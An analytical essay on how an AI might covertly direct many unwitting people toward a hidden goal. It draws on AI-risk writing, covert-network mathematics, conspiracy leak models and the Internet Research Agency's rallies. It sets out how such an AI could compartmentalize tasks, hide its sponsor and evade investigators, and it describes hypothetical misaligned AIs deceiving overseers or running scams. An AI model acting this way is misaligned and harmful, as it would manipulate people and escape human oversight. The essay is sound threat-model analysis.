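# How an AI could coordinate many unwitting people without a visible organizer

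## The scenario and what it assumes

Some writers on AI risk describe how an AI could act in the physical world without robots or open followers. The AI would persuade or hire many people separately and give each of them a small task that serves a goal none of them sees. An onlooker would notice only seemingly unconnected errands and no leader.

In a harmless invented example, a town has a white bandstand that its residents like. Over one month, twenty strangers answer separate advertisements for odd jobs. One measures the railings, another phones the council to ask which weekend the park is free, and three buy orange paint, each at a different shop. Two carry the tins to a shed in the park, one prints a notice about maintenance work, and one photographs the bandstand every evening and sends off the picture. The other eleven arrive on a Saturday with brushes, each believing that the council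 has hired them. By Sunday evening the bandstand is orange. All twenty did an honest errand, but none of them would have agreed to repaint the bandstand just because a stranger wanted it.

A person with a laptop could have organized all of this. In the scenario, an AI is the organizer, and what it organizes is far more serious than the bandstand. Writers on AI risk worry most about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

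### From one accomplice to many

The idea predates the AI systems that could try it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, and the others are hacking, strategizing, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. An AI with the social manipulation superpower could recruit human support, talk its gatekeepers into giving it an internet connection, or persuade states and organizations to change course. *Superintelligence 8*, a November 2014 reading-group summary of the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization.

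In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI uses human helpers during what he calls covert preparation, while it still has to conceal its plans. It might persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands", or earn money online and buy services. But Bostrom thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough, because the AI can design technology so advanced that machines can do the rest once somebody has carried out a few physical steps. He takes his example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who imagined an AI that orders materials from commercial laboratories and then pays, blackmails or fools one person into handling the parcels. Bostrom adds that finding a gullible internet user takes no more than human skill.

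A network of many people suits a weaker kind of AI, because a system that can build its own machines has little use for people to carry out its physical steps. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, warns that people who think only about superintelligence might miss a "dumb" AI that nevertheless has one crucial capability, such as social manipulation.

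The closest early version of the many-person scenario comes from an online discussion. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, which asked readers how an AI could take over using only technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years. One commenter imagined an AI that speaks through thousands of personas, or false identities. The personas earn money from blogs and freelance work, vouch for one another, and fund projects run by "unwitting humans" who think they have found an investor with wise ideas.

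Other readers were unimpressed. One called the request an invitation to tell scary stories, since it specified neither the AI's abilities nor its motives. The complaint is fair, because a story in which every message persuades and every helper delivers can't show where a real attempt would fail. Another commenter asked whether an AI at the head of a company would really control it or could act only within the role, so that it could negotiate a merger but not hire scientists to make nerve gas. People follow instructions that fit the job they think they have. An organizer can hand out only tasks that fit, but it is far from obvious that every large goal can be divided into such tasks.

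The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubted that greater intelligence brings greater power at all. Bostrom had pointed to the great power that humans gained from a comparatively small increase in brain size. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such gain, and that an AI might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Applied to this scenario, the objection is that an AI cannot get twenty strangers to answer an advertisement just by being cleverer than they are.

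Much of the later writing on AI takeover doesn't involve recruits. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the scenario he considers most likely, in which AI systems already run factories, data centers and most trading before anything goes wrong, and the danger is that they act together. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), describes an AI that deceives and manipulates the people who train and oversee it. These arguments don't depend on the recruitment scenario being plausible, and they give no particular reason to expect it.

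*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the idea to existing systems. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with limited human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Krook argues that such agents can already carry out physical tasks, though he writes that earlier researchers assumed they could not, or would need advanced robots first. If a user gives an agent a payment card and a login to a labor platform such as Fiverr or Upwork, the agent can hire people to drive, carry things, hold meetings, or check whether food smells bad. One platform, RentAHuman, is designed for AI agents to post jobs for people.

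Krook models the scenario on heist films, in which sometimes only the mastermind knows the whole plan and the specialists learn what they need for their own part. In one of his invented cases, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has hired people and set up a pyramid scheme. In Krook's account, such a crime could result from misalignment, from a user who wants it, or from an outsider who slips the agent false instructions.

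An agent with money and an account can already get a stranger to run an errand, and this part of the thesis is hard to dispute. Krook only predicts that agents "will soon" act as masterminds, and his scenarios are thought experiments about who would be legally responsible for the crime.

### Five requirements

Directing twenty people toward a hidden goal takes several more steps than hiring one person for an errand, and an attempt can fail at any of them. An organizer, human or AI, has to do five things.

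1. Reaching people. The organizer needs a channel to enough suitable people, and usually an account and a means of payment as well. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on AI and political power, counts almost a billion people within reach of chat interfaces. Those conversations are separate, though. A model that talks to a billion people has not thereby found the twenty who live near one bandstand.

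2. Getting them to act. Pay, persuasion, threats and existing convictions can all do this. Thousands may read an advertisement that twenty answer, and some of the twenty will stay at home on the day.

3. Dividing the goal into tasks. Each task has to look ordinary enough to accept, and the tasks together have to be enough for the goal. Nobody minds buying paint. Painting a landmark is another matter, which is why the organizer in the example needed the story about the council. Some goals include a step that no cover story could make ordinary.

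4. Hiding the sponsor or the purpose. How long the secret must last varies a great deal. The bandstand plan needs it until Sunday evening, and after that a discovery can embarrass the organizer but cannot stop the work. A plan that runs for years needs secrecy for years.

5. Combining and correcting the results. Somebody has to notice that the paint is the wrong shade, or that a carrier has kept the money and gone home, and send a replacement. The evening photographs served this end. Krook observes that in heist films the original plan almost always fails and the mastermind must think of another, and there is no reason to expect better luck with twenty strangers.

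The five requirements affect one another, so multiplying rough probabilities for each would give a misleading result. An organizer that persuades well can hide less, since people who share its goal need no cover story. Dividing the work into smaller tasks makes each one look more innocent, but it also means reaching more people and fitting more results together. An organizer that expects a quarter of its recruits to drop out can hire more.

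Most evidence bears on one or two of the five assumptions. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions is only loosely relevant to whether an AI could get people to act, because people can change their opinions without acting on them. It doesn't show whether the same chatbot could keep track of twenty people for a month.

### Who knows what, and who gives the orders

An unwitting recruit is a person who helps an effort without knowing who is behind it, what it is for, or both. The eleven painters knew they were painting a bandstand orange, but they were wrong about who wanted it. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, called rallies under invented names. The Americans who came knew the cause and often believed in it, but they too were wrong about who was behind the rallies. The person who measured the railings didn't know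 what the measurements were for, and would not have known even if the advertisement had carried the organizer's real name.

Each kind of ignorance takes a different question to clear up. The painter can learn the truth in a minute by calling the council, while the person with the tape measure has to ask what the measurements are for and get an honest reply. The distinction also limits what a case can prove. A case in which people unknowingly serve a foreign sponsor while doing something they believe in shows that a sponsor can hide, but not that anyone can lead people into an outcome they would reject, which is the more alarming half of the scenario.

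The word "sponsor" needs care when applied to AI agents, because a recruit may know that an AI posted the job without knowing whose AI it is or whether it is doing what its user asked. Criminal liability also depends heavily on what the recruit knew.

The usual way to keep participants unaware of a plan is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their own task requires. It works with more than one kind of structure. In the bandstand case, the advertisements came from a hub, the point in a network that sends out tasks and receives results. The shoppers, the carriers and the photographer each dealt only with the hub. If the hub disappears, the plan stops, because no one else knows it exists.

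The painters came closer to being a cell, a small group whose members know one another but not the rest of the organization. A cell can do work that needs several people at once, but its members can compare notes. The eleven painters might well discover that none of them has ever met anyone from the council. If the organizer had hired a foreman to hand out the brushes and cash, the foreman would have been an intermediary, a person who passes on tasks or money so that those below never meet those above. A set of cells that take orders through intermediaries still has a center. Krook imagines an AI version in which agents direct further agents, each branch hires its own people, and the branches have little or no information about one another.

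Leaderless resistance is different, although it can look the same from outside. Separate people or cells act on a shared cause without orders from a center. Suppose a pamphlet argues that all bandstands should be orange, and readers in a dozen towns, who have never been in contact, paint their local ones at night. The police have no hub to find. But the painters have to know the purpose, because nobody tells them what to do next, and nobody combines their results or corrects their mistakes. An AI that wrote the pamphlet would have influenced people without coordinating them. Because its participants have to know the purpose, leaderless resistance is also a poor model for a plan that participants must not understand.

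"No visible organizer" describes only what an observer can see. There may be no leader at all, or there may be a well-hidden hub. There may even be a false organizer in plain view, like the council that the painters believe is behind the work.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

There is no known case of a misaligned AI directing a network of this sort, so the evidence comes from several kinds of partial sources, which can prove different things. Theory can help work out what an organization gives up for secrecy under stated conditions, but not whether any such organization exists. Records of past cases can prove that somebody met some or all of the five requirements in real life, with real consequences. However, the organizers in older cases were human, and investigators can describe only the efforts that were discovered, so the best-hidden ones are missing. Datasets of many cases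 add patterns and frequencies, but they leave out the same undiscovered efforts. An experiment can isolate a single requirement and measure it against a control group, though usually with low stakes and volunteers who know they are in a study. Observations of AI agents at work come closest to the subject, but when an agent hires a stranger because its user asked it to, they show what the agent can do and very little about what it would do against its user's wishes.

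## Theory: what secrecy costs an organization

Members of a hidden organization have to communicate to get anything done, but every message, meeting and payment can lead an investigator from one member to the next. Sociologists, mathematicians and political scientists have studied this trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. They had human conspirators in mind, most of whom knew they were conspiring, so their results apply only partly to an AI that directs unwitting recruits.

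### Secret societies and price-fixers

In 1906 the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that secret societies tend to be highly centralized because they face a constant threat of betrayal and break up without a strong center. His example was the Waldenses, a religious movement that persecution drove into hiding in the thirteenth century. Because they could no longer hold regular assemblies, they split into branches with different doctrines, often hostile to one another, and declined.

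Simmel also described how secret societies protected their center. Many initiated newcomers by degrees, so that people who had not yet proved themselves had little to betray. Others hid their chiefs. The Welfic Knights, an Italian order of the early nineteenth century, had councils of six men who did not know one another and communicated only through a mediator called "The Visible". The Omladina, a Czech order that became known through a trial in 1893, was led by "thumbs" and "fingers". The first thumb knew all the other thumbs, who did not know each other. Each thumb gave orders to four fingers, who knew one another and instructed the ordinary members.

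Simmel thought that members of a secret society never forget that they belong to one, and that oaths and rituals keep the feeling alive. The bandstand organizer can't rely on that feeling, because its recruits don't know they are working for it. It doesn't need to hold ceremonies, but its recruits have no reason to keep quiet or to make an extra effort.

The sociologist Bonnie Erickson defined a secret society in 1981 as a lasting pattern of relationships that links people in secret activities. Many later researchers followed her in stressing pre-existing relationships. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of the field, describes the common view that such networks grow out of kinship and friendship because people in danger rely on those they already trust. An organizer that hires strangers online gives up this trust, but its recruits have no ties to one another, so an investigator who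 questions one of them cannot learn the others' names.

How much people need to communicate depends on the task. In 1993 Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner published a study of price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to openscienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, and Baker and Faulkner reconstructed who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies. Concealment influenced the networks more than efficiency did, but the product mattered too. Switchgear and transformers were fairly standard goods, and fixing their prices took little information. Switchgear companies could follow a rotating schedule that settled whose turn it was to bid low. Turbines were complicated and built to order, so the conspirators had to communicate more than secrecy alone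 would favor. This increased their risk, because every direct contact was a possible witness, and courts were more likely to convict people who had many contacts.

The distinction matters for any plan that relies on unwitting recruits. Repainting a bandstand resembles the switchgear case because the organizer can work out most of the plan in advance. A project in which each step depends on what the last one revealed is closer to the turbine case. A later cartel also seems to have limited communication where it could. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, used European Commission records to reconstruct communication among producers of graphite electrodes. They found a decentralized network with few links, and suggest that its designers kept the links few for security.

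### Cells and leaderless resistance

Cells became a standard form for revolutionary and resistance movements in the twentieth century. In the Algerian war of independence, the National Liberation Front organized its fighters in Algiers as a tree of small groups. French paratroopers broke the organization in 1957 by tracing its branches, torturing prisoners to get each new name. A tree slows investigators, but they always have another name to find, because somebody in each cell has to know somebody above it.

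Leaderless resistance was meant to remove that link. Ulius Amoss, a former American intelligence officer, proposed it in the early 1960s to resist a Communist takeover. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan organizer, took up the idea in 1983 for the American far right. Beam objected that cells still depend on central direction, which a government can infiltrate.

Organizations have decentralized under pressure. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, describe how al-Qaeda gave up its corporate style of command as scrutiny increased after September 11, 2001, and encouraged affiliates to operate independently. The affiliates could then turn against it. The Islamic State, which began as an affiliate, became one of al-Qaeda's strongest rivals.

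In a smaller-scale example, De Bie, De Poot and colleagues (2016) used Dutch police data from 2000 to 2013 to compare three jihadist networks. The structure shifted from hierarchical cells with a clear division of labor to dense, horizontal groups with less clear roles. The core members also changed, from experienced international veterans to home-grown radicals who often lacked expertise. Three networks are too few to show how much of the decline in organization came from the new structure and how much from the loss of the veterans.

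### A mathematical model of the trade-off

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, made the trade-off between information and secrecy calculable. They represent an organization as a graph, with a point for each of its n people and a line between any two who communicate directly, and ask which connected graph best balances the two goals.

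The information measure depends on distance, meaning the smallest number of links a message has to cross to get from one person to another:

I = n(n − 1) ÷ (sum of the distances over all ordered pairs)

Counting ordered pairs includes each pair of people twice, once in each direction. If everyone talks to everyone, every distance is 1 and so is I, and longer routes make I smaller.

The secrecy measure is the share of the network that should remain unexposed, on average, after investigators detect one person:

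S = sum over all people of (chance that this person is the one detected) × (share of the network still unexposed afterwards)

In the simplest version everyone runs the same risk of detection, and a detected person exposes all direct contacts but nobody further away.

In a star of ten people, one person is in the center and the other nine know only the center. The center is one step from each of the nine, who are two steps from each other. Counted in both directions, the distances add up to 162, so I is 90/162, or 0.56. If investigators catch one of the nine, they also find the center, and eight people stay hidden. If they catch the center, they find everybody. S is therefore 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

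Lindelauf and colleagues score a graph by multiplying the two measures, a rule from bargaining theory that treats secrecy and information as two parties with equal claims. The star scores 0.40. A ring, in which each person knows two neighbors, is almost as secret, with S at 0.70, but messages take so long to get around it that I is only 0.36 and the product is 0.25. In a complete network, where everyone knows everyone, one arrest exposes the whole group, so S and the product are both 0.

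The complete network scores better if investigators can miss some of a detected person's contacts. Let p be the chance that they discover any given link. With ten people, the star then scores 0.5 − 0.1p and the complete network 0.9 − 0.9p. The two scores are equal at p = 0.5, whatever the size of the group. The complete network, where everyone talks directly to everyone else, scores higher when p is below 0.5, and the star, where all communication goes through one person, scores higher when p is above it.

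Equal risk is a reasonable assumption at the start of an operation. The documentation of *R/secrecy.R*, a program that computes these measures, explains that central people are more likely to attract attention later on. In this version of the model, each person's risk is proportional to their number of contacts plus one. The center of a ten-person star accounts for 36 percent of the detection risk, and the star's secrecy falls from 0.72 to 0.51.

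The formulas give these results for five ways of connecting ten people:

| Structure | I | S, equal risk | Product | S, risk by position | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Ring | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Ring in which opposite members also know each other | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Three cells of three, whose leaders know a coordinator | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
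| Complete network | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The star performs best when every member faces equal risk. When risk depends on position, Lindelauf and colleagues find that the best structures are rings with extra links, or wheels, which are rings with a center. If they judge how well information travels by the longest distance in the network instead of the average, the best structures resemble windmills, with several tight groups around a shared center.

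Chuang and D'Orsogna call these best-performing shapes cellular, but most people picture cells differently. The network in the fourth row of the table is closer to the Omladina, and it does worse than the star in both versions. In that network, a message between members of different cells has to cross four links.

Cells can also share members. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers model this in a later paper, *One-mode projection analysis and design of covert affiliation networks*, and find that a uniform star of cells does best among tree-like arrangements with the same number of cells.

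### What the model leaves out

Two features of the model matter a great deal for the AI scenario, and they work in opposite directions.

The information measure counts the distance between every pair of people. In the bandstand plan, the person who measured the railings never needs to contact the person who bought the paint. Only the distance to the hub matters, and in a star that distance is always 1. The model therefore undervalues the star for an organizer trying to keep its recruits separate.

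However, exposure in the model stops after one step. When investigators catch an outer member of the star, they discover only the center, and the other eight people stay hidden. Real investigators would go on to the center's contacts and find everyone. In the ring, a second step would still leave five of the ten hidden. The star's high secrecy score holds only if investigators can't get past the center.

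*Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) reports that networks that balance secrecy and information hold up well when authorities remove their best-connected members. A star network does not, because its members are connected only through the one at the center.

*On heterogeneous covert networks* reports that the theory explains most aspects of the network that bombed Bali in 2002, although some contacts were riskier than others. *Leaderless covert networks* finds that members of near-optimal networks are roughly equal in importance, which supports the idea that covert organizations do well without leaders. Members differ more in importance, however, when some communicate much more often than others. An AI that handles every conversation itself is an extreme case of that exception.

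The cells behind attacks in Southeast Asia and Madrid fit the theory less well. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe an analysis showing that these cells became more densely connected as the attacks approached and did little to reorganize for secrecy. One explanation is that rearranging relationships takes time and effort, and people who feel safe would rather get on with the plan.

The evidence is also hard to interpret. *Dark network resilience in a hostile environment* attributes some of the field's disagreement to measurement, because the usual measure of density falls as a network grows and different studies count different kinds of relationships. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) adds that the people who observe a covert network determine which ties appear in the data, and that researchers have given these biases little attention.

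Researchers often write as if covert networks had a design, but Oliver knows of no evidence that members can see the whole structure or plan changes to it. For human networks, this is a serious objection to any model of optimal design. It is much weaker when the organizer is software that recruits everyone itself, because the software could choose the structure from the start and would have a complete map of it.

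### Why leaders keep records

Lindelauf's conspirators communicate because they have to coordinate. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that leaders also communicate because they don't fully trust their own people. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a leader delegates work to someone whose wishes differ from the leader's and whose conduct the leader can't easily see. Some operatives want more violence than the leaders consider politically useful, and some spend the organization's money on themselves.

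Leaders respond as managers elsewhere do, by asking for reports, checking expenses and keeping lists of personnel. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept payrolls and expense records, and American forces captured some of them. The dilemma in Shapiro's title is that leaders need such records to control money and violence, but keeping them creates evidence against the whole group. Shapiro expects leaders to tighten control when their political aims require careful use of force, and to loosen it when security forces press them hard.

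Unwitting recruits make the agency problem worse in one respect. A terrorist who pads his expenses still has some commitment to the cause, but a man who agreed to carry paint for forty dollars doesn't care about the bandstand. He may well keep the money and stay home if he can. The organizer can protect itself by paying only on delivery, but then it needs proof, such as a photograph or a receipt.

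Asking workers for a photograph of their work would not look odd on an online labor platform, because other employers there do the same. This gives the organizer an advantage over a terrorist who keeps a ledger, which incriminates its owner. But the terrorist can burn the ledger, while the organizer probably cannot delete the platform's copy of the job, the payment and the photograph.

### How long many people can keep a secret

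It seems obvious that a secret is harder to keep when more people share it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to say how much harder. His main targets were popular theories about faked moon landings and suppressed cancer cures, which would require enormous numbers of silent participants. The formula is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the probability of at least one fatal leak within t years, N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a year.

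Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the time until exposure and assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least one half by then. He deliberately chose figures that favored the conspirators. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing the secret, which lowers the estimated chance that any one of them would leak it and gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, about four in a million.

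With that value, 1,257 people trying to keep a secret for ten years have a 5 percent chance of failure. The FBI case gives a p about sixty times higher, which raises that chance to 93 percent. Because the range is so wide, the formula has little predictive power for a group of this size, although it still counts heavily against a conspiracy of 400,000.

The estimates of p may also be too high, because all three secrets came out. Grimes accepts this but expects his generous assumptions to outweigh it. He also assumes that a single leak ends a conspiracy, which his own cases contradict. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before his complaints became public. In the Tuskegee case, people raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but the experiment continued until 1972.

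The mathematics has faults too. In one of Grimes's graphs, the probability that a conspiracy has failed climbs to 38 percent after 29 years and then declines because the conspirators are dying. That decline is impossible, because a secret that is out stays out. The calculation multiplies the whole elapsed time by the risk from those still alive, when it should add up the risk from each year. Also, φ can never exceed 1, so even a conspiracy of a billion people would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a year.

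Even a corrected formula would not fit an AI with unwitting recruits. Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of a deception toward N, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders. If an AI organized the bandstand plan, no human would know the plan, so N would be 0 and the formula would give no risk of failure however long the plan ran.

Unwitting recruits can't betray a plan they have never heard of, but they also have no reason to be discreet. A knowing conspirator may say nothing for years and then tell a journalist everything. A recruit who bought orange paint may mention it to a neighbor that evening, and the neighbor may sit on the council. Such a remark is far more likely than a confession but reveals far less, so the danger to the organizer is that somebody puts several of them together.

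### When the hub is software

Most of the theory assumes that the center of a network is a person, who can manage only a limited number of others. Suppose a human handler can manage ten recruits, and a supervisor can manage ten handlers. An operation with 1,000 recruits then needs 100 handlers, 10 supervisors and one leader, so 111 people know at least part of the secret. On Grimes's highest estimate of p, the chance of a fatal leak within five years would be 13 percent. Any of the 111 might also steal, quarrel with a superior or make a deal with the police.

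An AI could hold all 1,000 conversations itself, or divide them among copies. Either arrangement removes the middle layers, whose members investigators have traditionally arrested and persuaded to cooperate. It also removes the part of Shapiro's problem that concerns lieutenants, at least if the copies reliably pursue the same goal. Krook's branching agents, which hire people independently of one another, would bring some of that problem back. Branches with no information about one another can't expose each other, but they could undermine each other's work without detecting it.

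Running the whole operation through one AI reduces the need for handlers but leaves other traces. If one account pays everyone, a single inquiry to the payment company can reveal the whole list of recruits. An AI that runs on a provider's computers may leave logs of every prompt and reply. Those logs would be a better record than a human organizer's memory, which an investigator can only ask about. The messages may also reveal the organizer, because one system that writes to a thousand people is likely to repeat phrases and give instructions in the same order.

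A software hub is also a single point of failure. If a provider closes the hub's account, all the recruits lose contact at once and the plan stops, whereas a human organization may survive its leader's arrest because others know enough to continue.

An AI might have a backup copy elsewhere, but the copy would need a file showing who has been hired, what each person has done and what comes next. That file would be a complete record of the operation, more useful to an investigator than anything al-Qaeda in Iraq wrote down.

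Criminals have already built hubs for controlling computers that are hard to shut down. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) describes Flashback, malicious software for Apple computers whose operators switched between servers to avoid detection, and compares this arrangement with the tree structure of a human covert network. Spreading the hub over several machines protects it against the loss of one. An infected computer will accept a command from any server with the right credentials, but a person who has spent two weeks discussing a job with "Martin from the parks department" will notice if Martin forgets what they agreed on. Every server in a hub that coordinates people therefore needs access to the same conversation history.

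Whether a software hub is safer than a human one depends largely on who controls the records. An AI that works through an ordinary commercial provider and an ordinary labor platform has fewer potential traitors than a human organizer but leaves far more evidence with third parties, though that evidence is useful only to someone who looks for it. An AI that ran on its own computers and paid through many separate accounts would leave less evidence in any one place, but it would first have to obtain the computers and accounts.

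### Directing people who do not know why

Compartmentalization has a cost that neither Lindelauf's model nor Grimes's formula includes. People who don't know the purpose of a task can't tell when it has gone wrong or find another way to achieve that purpose. If the shop has run out of orange paint, a conspirator who knows the plan will buy red and yellow and mix them. Someone who knows only that a stranger wants orange paint will go home or buy the wrong color. Many armies teach officers to explain the aim of an order so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. An organizer that hides the aim has to foresee every difficulty or notice it in time to send new instructions.

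This is a strong objection to the scenario, but it applies more to some recruits than to others. The eleven painters are wrong about the sponsor but know what the result should look like, so they can cover the wet paint if it rains and share brushes if one breaks. Recruits who are unaware only of the sponsor can use their judgment almost as well as real employees.

Recruits who don't know the purpose are in a worse position, and a false purpose helps them only as long as it calls for the same actions as the real one. If the man who photographs the bandstand thinks he is documenting sunsets, he will stay home on a cloudy evening, even if the real purpose requires a photograph.

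The hub may not need to foresee everything if its recruits report often. A human organizer with twenty helpers would soon tire of reading their messages, but an AI could answer each one within seconds and change the plan every hour. It could use the recruits only to observe and act, and do all of the thinking itself. This may well be enough for a slow task in one place.

But frequent reports increase the risk of exposure. Suppose each exchange between the hub and a recruit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making somebody suspicious, independently of the others. If twenty recruits each have one exchange at the start and one at the end, there are 40 exchanges and a 4 percent chance that at least one arouses suspicion. If all twenty report every day for four weeks, there are 560 exchanges, and the chance rises to 43 percent. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, and real exchanges are not independent,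 since a recruit who has reported without trouble for two weeks may stop wondering about it. Still, closer control requires more traffic, which in Lindelauf's terms raises p, the chance that investigators discover a link.

Recruits also report only what they think is worth mentioning. The photographer sends his picture every evening as agreed, but he doesn't mention that residents have begun collecting signatures to protect the white bandstand, because he has no idea that this matters to anyone. The hub could ask every recruit about everything unusual in the area, but questions about local petitions would seem strange coming from a client who pays for sunset pictures. Live video would show more than the recruit could report, but asking for it would seem even stranger.

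An organizer can sometimes avoid supervising people closely by hiring more of them than it needs. If each shopper brings back the right paint three times out of four, and their failures are independent, three shoppers will produce at least one correct purchase 98 percent of the time. This works when the spare results do no harm. Two extra tins of paint can be stored, but if two extra crews of painters arrive at the same bandstand at the same time, the crews will ask each other who sent them.

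## The Internet Research Agency's rallies in the United States

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St. Petersburg funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. From 2015 to 2017, its employees posed online as American activists and urged people to attend political rallies in American cities. Protesters know what a protest is for, so the Agency largely avoided the difficulty of directing people who don't know the purpose of their actions.

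The evidence is unusually good for a covert operation. Special counsel Robert Mueller's *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (2019) drew on private messages from the false accounts and on the Agency's internal documents. Mueller found no evidence that any American had knowingly coordinated with the operation.

### From an announcement to a crowd

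The Agency began its American work in 2014 with false personal accounts and later added pages for invented groups. Its first attempt to gather people in person seems to have been in spring 2015, when employees used Facebook to offer free hot dogs in New York. The response encouraged them to use the site's event pages much more often. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported this in October 2019, citing the Russian news outlet RBC.

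According to the Mueller report, a typical rally began when a persona that already had followers, such as a Facebook group, announced the event. Agency employees then wrote privately to many of those followers and asked them to come. Among the people who showed interest, they looked for someone willing to act as coordinator. The persona usually said it couldn't attend because it had another commitment or was in a different part of the country. Employees also alerted the press and told reporters to speak to the coordinator. After the rally they posted photographs and videos on the persona's accounts, which presumably made the next invitation more convincing.

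In the bandstand example, the painters thought they were working for a council that had never heard of them. The Agency had a more convincing cover, because anyone who asked who was in charge of a rally could meet its organizer, a real American with sincere convictions who was also an unwitting recruit.

*United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, a U.S. Department of Justice indictment from February 2018, gives the timetable of several rallies. Its claims are accusations, but Mueller later supported many of them with the accounts' own messages. On May 31, 2016, a persona called Matt Skiber began asking dozens of pro-Trump Facebook groups for help with a rally near Trump Tower in New York. Agency employees bought advertisements on June 1 and sent press releases to local media on June 4. On June 5 they contacted a Trump campaign volunteer, who agreed to provide signs. On June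 23 Skiber offered an American money for posters and a megaphone if they would recruit others. The rally took place on June 25, less than four weeks after the first message.

A larger plan for Florida that August relied more on organizations that already existed. The choice of state came partly from an activist in Texas, who in June had advised one of the personas to concentrate on closely contested "purple" states, including Florida. Employees adopted the phrase. The Agency then wrote to grassroots groups that supported Trump, and many agreed to take part and act as local coordinators. A county chair for the Trump campaign suggested two more sites. Advertisements reached over 59,000 Facebook users in Florida, and over 8,300 of them clicked.

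The personas told Florida groups that they had volunteers in about 25 places, and later told a campaign official that 13 locations were certain. The Senate Intelligence Committee names two places where people gathered, Fort Lauderdale and Coral Springs. The indictment mentions a third, West Palm Beach, and a post on Trump's Facebook page thanked supporters in Miami. There may have been other gatherings, but the personas probably exaggerated the number. A coordinator in one town could not easily check on the others, so the claim could help recruit people even if it was false.

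### How many rallies there were

Mueller identified dozens of rallies. The earliest was a "confederate rally" in the Houston area that an Agency account announced on Instagram for November 14, 2015, as the Texas radio station KUT reported. Some rallies drew hundreds of people, and others drew few or none.

Facebook's figures are much larger, but they are for announced events. CNN (2018) reported that the Agency created 129 Facebook events between 2015 and 2017. About 62,500 users marked that they would attend, and another 25,800 said they were interested. Facebook told the Senate committee that it had no data on whether the events took place.

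RBC estimated that the Agency spent about $80,000 to support 100 American activists, who organized 40 protests. This is about $2,000 per protest, excluding the cost of the staff in St. Petersburg. KUT reports that some announced events never took place. The gap between the 40 protests and the 129 event pages suggests that there were many such events, but the two figures come from different counts and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

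### Paid tasks and a birthday sign

From March 2016, the budget the Agency sent to Concord, Prigozhin's company, had an entry for "activists". Mueller found that the Agency paid a Florida woman over $1,000 to attend rallies in Florida and New York dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison jumpsuit. It paid another American to build a cage on a flatbed truck, large enough to hold an actress in that costume. An activist received over $1,000 in connection with several Black social justice rallies in November and December 2016. Other jobs had little to do with rallies. One recruit walked around New York in a Santa Claus costume and a Trump mask, and another earned about $700 for teaching 12 self-defense classes in a park.

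The cage and the costume had to arrive at the same event, so this is the closest the Agency came to dividing one task among strangers. But the division hid very little. The person who built a cage for a mock Hillary Clinton must have understood the political message and was wrong only about who was paying.

The Agency kept records on its recruits. Mueller's team recovered a spreadsheet of over 100 Americans the Agency had recruited through Instagram. It listed each person's contact details, the account that had contacted them, and the tasks they had been asked to do. The indictment describes a list of similar size, updated on August 24, 2016, which also summarized the recruits' political views. An internal map from May 2016 showed past and future rallies, the size of each, and the American groups that had agreed to help. The terrorist leaders Shapiro describes kept records for much the same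 reason, and the Agency's files, like theirs, became evidence against it.

One task differed from the others because the agency hid its meaning from the person who did it. On May 29, 2016, an American stood in front of the White House with a sign that read "Happy 55th Birthday Dear Boss". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a false account had told the person that the sign was for a leader and funder of the group. Prigozhin turned 55 three days later. In December, another false account persuaded an activist from Charlotte, North Carolina, to pose with a New Year's greeting to "Brother Eugene", which uses the English form of Prigozhin's first name, Yevgeny.

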